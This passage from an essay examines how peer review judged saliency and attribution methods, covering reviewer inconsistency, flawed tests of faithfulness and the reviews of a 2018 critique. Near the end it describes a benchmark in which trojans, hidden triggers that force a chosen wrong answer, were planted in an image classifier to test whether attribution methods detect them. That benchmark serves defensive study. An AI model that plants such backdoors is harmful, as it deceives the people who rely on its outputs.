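where $f_i$ is the part on which all reviewers of the paper agree, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's own view of the paper. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, the model gives $f$ a variance of 1.28 and $\epsilon$ a variance of 1.27. After correction for harshness, then, half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper, this much subjectivity led a second committee to accept about 63% of the first committee's choices. The actual figure was about 50%, with a standard error of 8 points.

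$f_i$, which Cortes and Lawrence call the objective quality of a paper, measures only agreement among reviewers. If every reviewer likes sharp, recognizable saliency maps, that shared preference raises $f_i$ whether or not the maps are faithful. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would be perfectly consistent but still wrong.

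They also compared review scores with later citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, a paper's score had almost no correlation with the logarithm of its citations (0.051, with a standard error of 0.049). Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. However, citations measure influence rather than faithfulness, and guided backpropagation became very influential despite its failure.

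Because of this noise, chance partly determined which saliency methods fell in the main-conference group and which in the workshop group. Any real link between faithfulness and acceptance would therefore look weaker in the table than it is. The experiments cover only NeurIPS, though, and journals such as *PLOS ONE* select papers differently.

### What reviewers were shown

Consistent reviewers could not have done much better with the evidence they had, and some of them were not assessing an explanation method. Springenberg and colleagues asked whether image classifiers need max-pooling layers and concluded that convolutional layers can do the same job. They used guided backpropagation to look inside the resulting network. Zeiler and Fergus likewise used the deconvnet to find weaknesses in the best image classifier of the time and build a more accurate one. A reviewer could reasonably accept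 either paper for its networks without forming a view on whether the pictures explained a classification.

Most of the papers offered example pictures, but readers cannot use these to tell a faithful map from the output of an edge detector. Localization scores are more objective, but a method that marks the main object in a photograph will score well even if it marks the same object for every class.

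The results of a user study depend on the question people are asked. In the study by Selvaraju and colleagues, viewers shown guided Grad-CAM maps identified the depicted class in 61% of cases, a higher rate than with guided backpropagation alone. But the study did not test the fine detail within the highlighted region, and that detail still came from guided backpropagation.

The case for PatternAttribution was more theoretical. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) began by showing that the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and LRP give the wrong explanation even for a linear model. They argued that a method should work on the simplest networks before anyone applies it to networks with millions of parameters.

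A case with two inputs illustrates the problem. Let $s$ be the signal that the model should recover and $d$ a distractor, with

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The model recovers $s$ by computing $x_1 - x_2$, so its weights are $w = (1, -1)$. The gradient therefore gives $x_2$ as much weight as $x_1$, although $x_2$ contains none of the signal. PatternAttribution corrects this. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and each has variance 1, then

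$$\mathrm{cov}[x] = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{cov}[x]\,w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w^T\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w = 1$$

The estimated signal direction is $(1,0)$, and multiplying it by the weights, entry by entry, gives $(1,0)$. All the credit goes to $x_1$.

This answer is right if the map is meant to show where the signal lies in the data. But the model does use $x_2$, since its output falls by 1 when $x_2$ rises by 1 and $x_1$ stays the same. A map that is faithful to the model's computation would have to show that, as the gradient does. The argument for PatternAttribution was therefore partly an argument for locating the signal in the data rather than for being faithful to the model.

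The linear test also could not have exposed the failure that Sixt and colleagues found two years later. The scores lose their dependence on the upper layers only after many backward steps, and a linear model has just one. A method should work in simple cases, but success there did not carry over to deep networks. Kindermans and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR 2018, so it had passed a full conference review.

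Derivations were similarly limited as evidence of faithfulness. LRP and deep Taylor decomposition guarantee that the total relevance passed down from each layer equals the total that reached it. A reviewer could check this guarantee on paper, but it doesn't determine which pixels receive the relevance, so a rule that gave the whole score to the top left pixel would also satisfy it.

PatternAttribution's reviewers could have asked for a better test, a comparison of the maps for two classes in the same photograph. This takes only one extra backward pass, and Selvaraju and colleagues had already done it in 2016 with a picture of a cat and a dog. Adebayo and colleagues note that Mahendran and Vedaldi also reported, at ECCV in 2016, that some of these methods produce much the same picture whichever unit of the network they are meant to explain.

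Weak evidence was common well beyond these fourteen methods. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers that had introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences over seven years. One in three evaluated the method only with anecdotal evidence, a few examples for the reader to judge by eye. Only one in five tested it on users. All of these papers had been accepted, so reviewers evidently did not require stronger evidence.

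For the third of the reviewed papers that offered only anecdotal evidence, acceptance can't have been a judgement about faithfulness, since nothing in them tested it. Their methods may still be faithful. SmoothGrad's paper also relied on example pictures, and the method passed the sanity checks. The other two thirds didn't necessarily measure faithfulness either, because a numerical evaluation may measure something else, such as localization.

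*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* gives a reason why judging by eye is especially risky in this field. Intuition raises good questions, but researchers have to test it with falsifiable hypotheses, and it fails in high dimensions even for something as familiar as the bell curve. A single draw from a standard bell curve usually lies close to the average of zero. But if each of the 150,528 values in a colour image is such a draw, the image as a whole almost always lies about 388 units from the average. People who judge saliency maps by eye rely on intuitions about networks that work in spaces of this size.

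### The reviews of the 2018 critique

NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, including the one by Adebayo and colleagues. That paper's three reviewers disagreed about as much as one would expect from the consistency experiments.

The first reviewer gave the paper a 7 for its novelty and potential impact but, because of flaws in the experiments and presentation, would not have argued strongly against rejection. The second found both tests sound and called the experiments extensive, but rated the paper "marginally below acceptance" because it offered little discussion of its results and left out measurements that would have been easy to make. The third asked for more methods and a clear statement of which ones to use, and raised the score to 8 after reading the authors' reply.

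Several of the reviewers' objections anticipated later debates. The first reviewer asked what would happen if the layers were randomized from the input upwards, which Hedström and colleagues tried five years later. The third doubted the label test because the features a network uses to memorize an image may be the same ones that help to classify it, in which case a faithful map need not change much. This reviewer also thought that edges in the map of a one-layer convolutional network might be correct, since such a network is little more than an edge detector. The same reviewer considered the special role of black pixels in gradient times input a better reason to avoid the method than any of the randomization results.

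The reviews also improved the paper. The third reviewer welcomed the additional methods and the ImageNet results in the authors' reply. The first reviewer had asked which rank correlation the paper used and requested a numerical comparison with an edge detector. The published version specifies the Spearman correlation, compares the maps with an edge detector by SSIM, and lists which methods pass and which fail.

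The third reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 paper on misleading explanations wrongly trusted a method because of its theory. The reviewer complained that all the tested methods were versions of the gradient or of gradient times input, and suggested adding PatternNet, which seemed "nicely theoretically founded". Adebayo and colleagues did not include it in the paper. When Sixt and colleagues tested PatternNet and PatternAttribution in 2020, they found that both ignored the upper layers.

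The first reviewer came closest to finding an error in the experiments. The submitted paper described guided backpropagation as setting activations to zero, when the method sets negative gradients to zero, and the reviewer asked whether the implementation was correct. The reviewer also noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them.

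The second observation points to a definite fault. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, so its result must be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. In one figure, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner no weight, yet the guided Grad-CAM map was not blank there. The figure may have shown guided backpropagation twice. If the measurements had the same fault, the guided Grad-CAM result was not a separate finding from the guided backpropagation result. Moving guided Grad-CAM to the disputed methods would change the count to two of seven against two of four (p = 0.58).

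Nothing establishes that the reviewer had spotted the bug behind the erratum that Adebayo and colleagues posted in 2020. The reviewer objected to a wrong description of the backward rule and to two sets of maps that should have differed from each other, whereas the bug concerned maps that should have changed when the weights did. The published paper describes the backward rule correctly but still contains the claim of complete invariance, so correcting the description did not remove the bug.

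The first reviewer described the symptom of the bug in their summary, writing that guided backpropagation gives very similar maps whether or not all the weights are random, but treated this as the paper's surprising result. At ICML that summer, Nie and colleagues had shown contrary evidence, guided backpropagation maps that changed as more of the lower layers received trained weights. Three reviewers and a senior reviewer let the claim through, and it stood for two years. Reviewers of critical papers evidently face the same difficulty as reviewers of new methods, because they rarely rerun the code.

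### How other critics fared

The strongest argument in favour of peer review is that most of the main refutations also came through it, including at conferences that had accepted unfaithful methods. NeurIPS published the paper by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018 and the remove-and-retrain benchmark of Hooker and colleagues in 2019. ICML published the papers by Nie and colleagues in 2018 and Sixt and colleagues in 2020, and EMNLP published Hewitt and Liang's in 2019. CVPR also published Binder and colleagues' criticism of the randomization test in 2023.

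Other papers appeared in less formal outlets. Google lists the input-shift paper by Kindermans and colleagues as a workshop paper from NIPS (now NeurIPS) 2017, and it later became a chapter in a book on explainable AI. Sundararajan and Taly posted their defence of integrated gradients as a preprint, and Yona and Greenfeld published their objection to the choice of tasks as a workshop paper. The three works have not held up equally well. The input-shift result depends on how the user chooses a baseline, while Sundararajan and Taly were right about signed scores.

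Acceptance as a conference paper doesn't seem to separate stronger critiques from weaker ones very sharply. The success of the published critiques may also give too favourable a picture, because nobody can count the ones that reviewers rejected and their authors abandoned.

Peer review may have been better at recognizing refutations than at recognizing faithful methods, because critiques were probably easier to review. An author can refute the claim that a map is faithful by showing one change that should alter the map but does not, whereas supporting the claim requires a test of faithfulness, and for years there was no accepted one. Reviewers can check the rank-one theorem of Sixt and colleagues line by line, and can understand their comparison of a cat map with a dog map at a glance.

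The refutations came years after the methods were published. Springenberg and colleagues posted guided backpropagation in December 2014, and the first randomization results appeared in 2018. The proof that the z+ version of LRP fails came five years after its publication, and the proof for PatternAttribution came after two. During those years, practitioners used the methods on brain scans and other medical images. The literature did correct itself, but knowing that it would do so would not have helped a reader in 2016.

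In research on probing, Conneau and colleagues included an untrained encoder as a random baseline alongside the main result in their ACL 2018 paper. Zhang and Bowman published their comparison with untrained networks at a workshop the same year. The control appeared at both a main conference and a workshop, and its use depended on the researchers rather than the venue.

### Conclusions drawn by alignment researchers

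Räuker, Ho and colleagues, who want to use interpretability to find dangerous behaviour in AI systems, surveyed more than 300 works in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), mostly on methods that explain the internal parts of networks. They argue that current interpretability research is largely unproductive. They say researchers too often present an interpretation as a conclusion when it is a hypothesis about the network. They recommend judging methods by whether they help an engineer diagnose and repair a network, and call for benchmarks that measure this.

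Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, extended the argument in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of Alignment Forum posts. Casper argues that the field has produced many papers but few tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives, and blames this partly on evaluation by intuition. Because Casper contributed to both works, they are not independent criticisms.

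Casper and colleagues then built a benchmark of the kind they had called for in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (NeurIPS 2023). They planted trojans in an image classifier. These are hidden triggers that make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They tested 16 saliency and attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger, which made the task easier, but the methods still often failed to highlight it. This result agrees with the weak results on planted hospital tags. The benchmark is more relevant to safety than a randomization test because it measures whether a method finds a deliberately planted fault.

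Research published outside conferences did not offer better evidence. Much of the work on the inner workings of networks by people concerned with AI safety appeared as blog posts or on companies' own websites. Casper criticises it as well as peer-reviewed work, citing its hand-picked examples, toy problems and lack of practical results.

Two studies of sparse autoencoders show that the venue can be a poor guide to whether a paper ran a particular control. Bricken and colleagues tested a language model with random weights, in a study Anthropic published on its own site without conference review. Cunningham and colleagues did not run this control, though their paper went through review at ICLR 2024. A reader deciding whether to trust either set of features would have learned more from checking for the control than from the venue.
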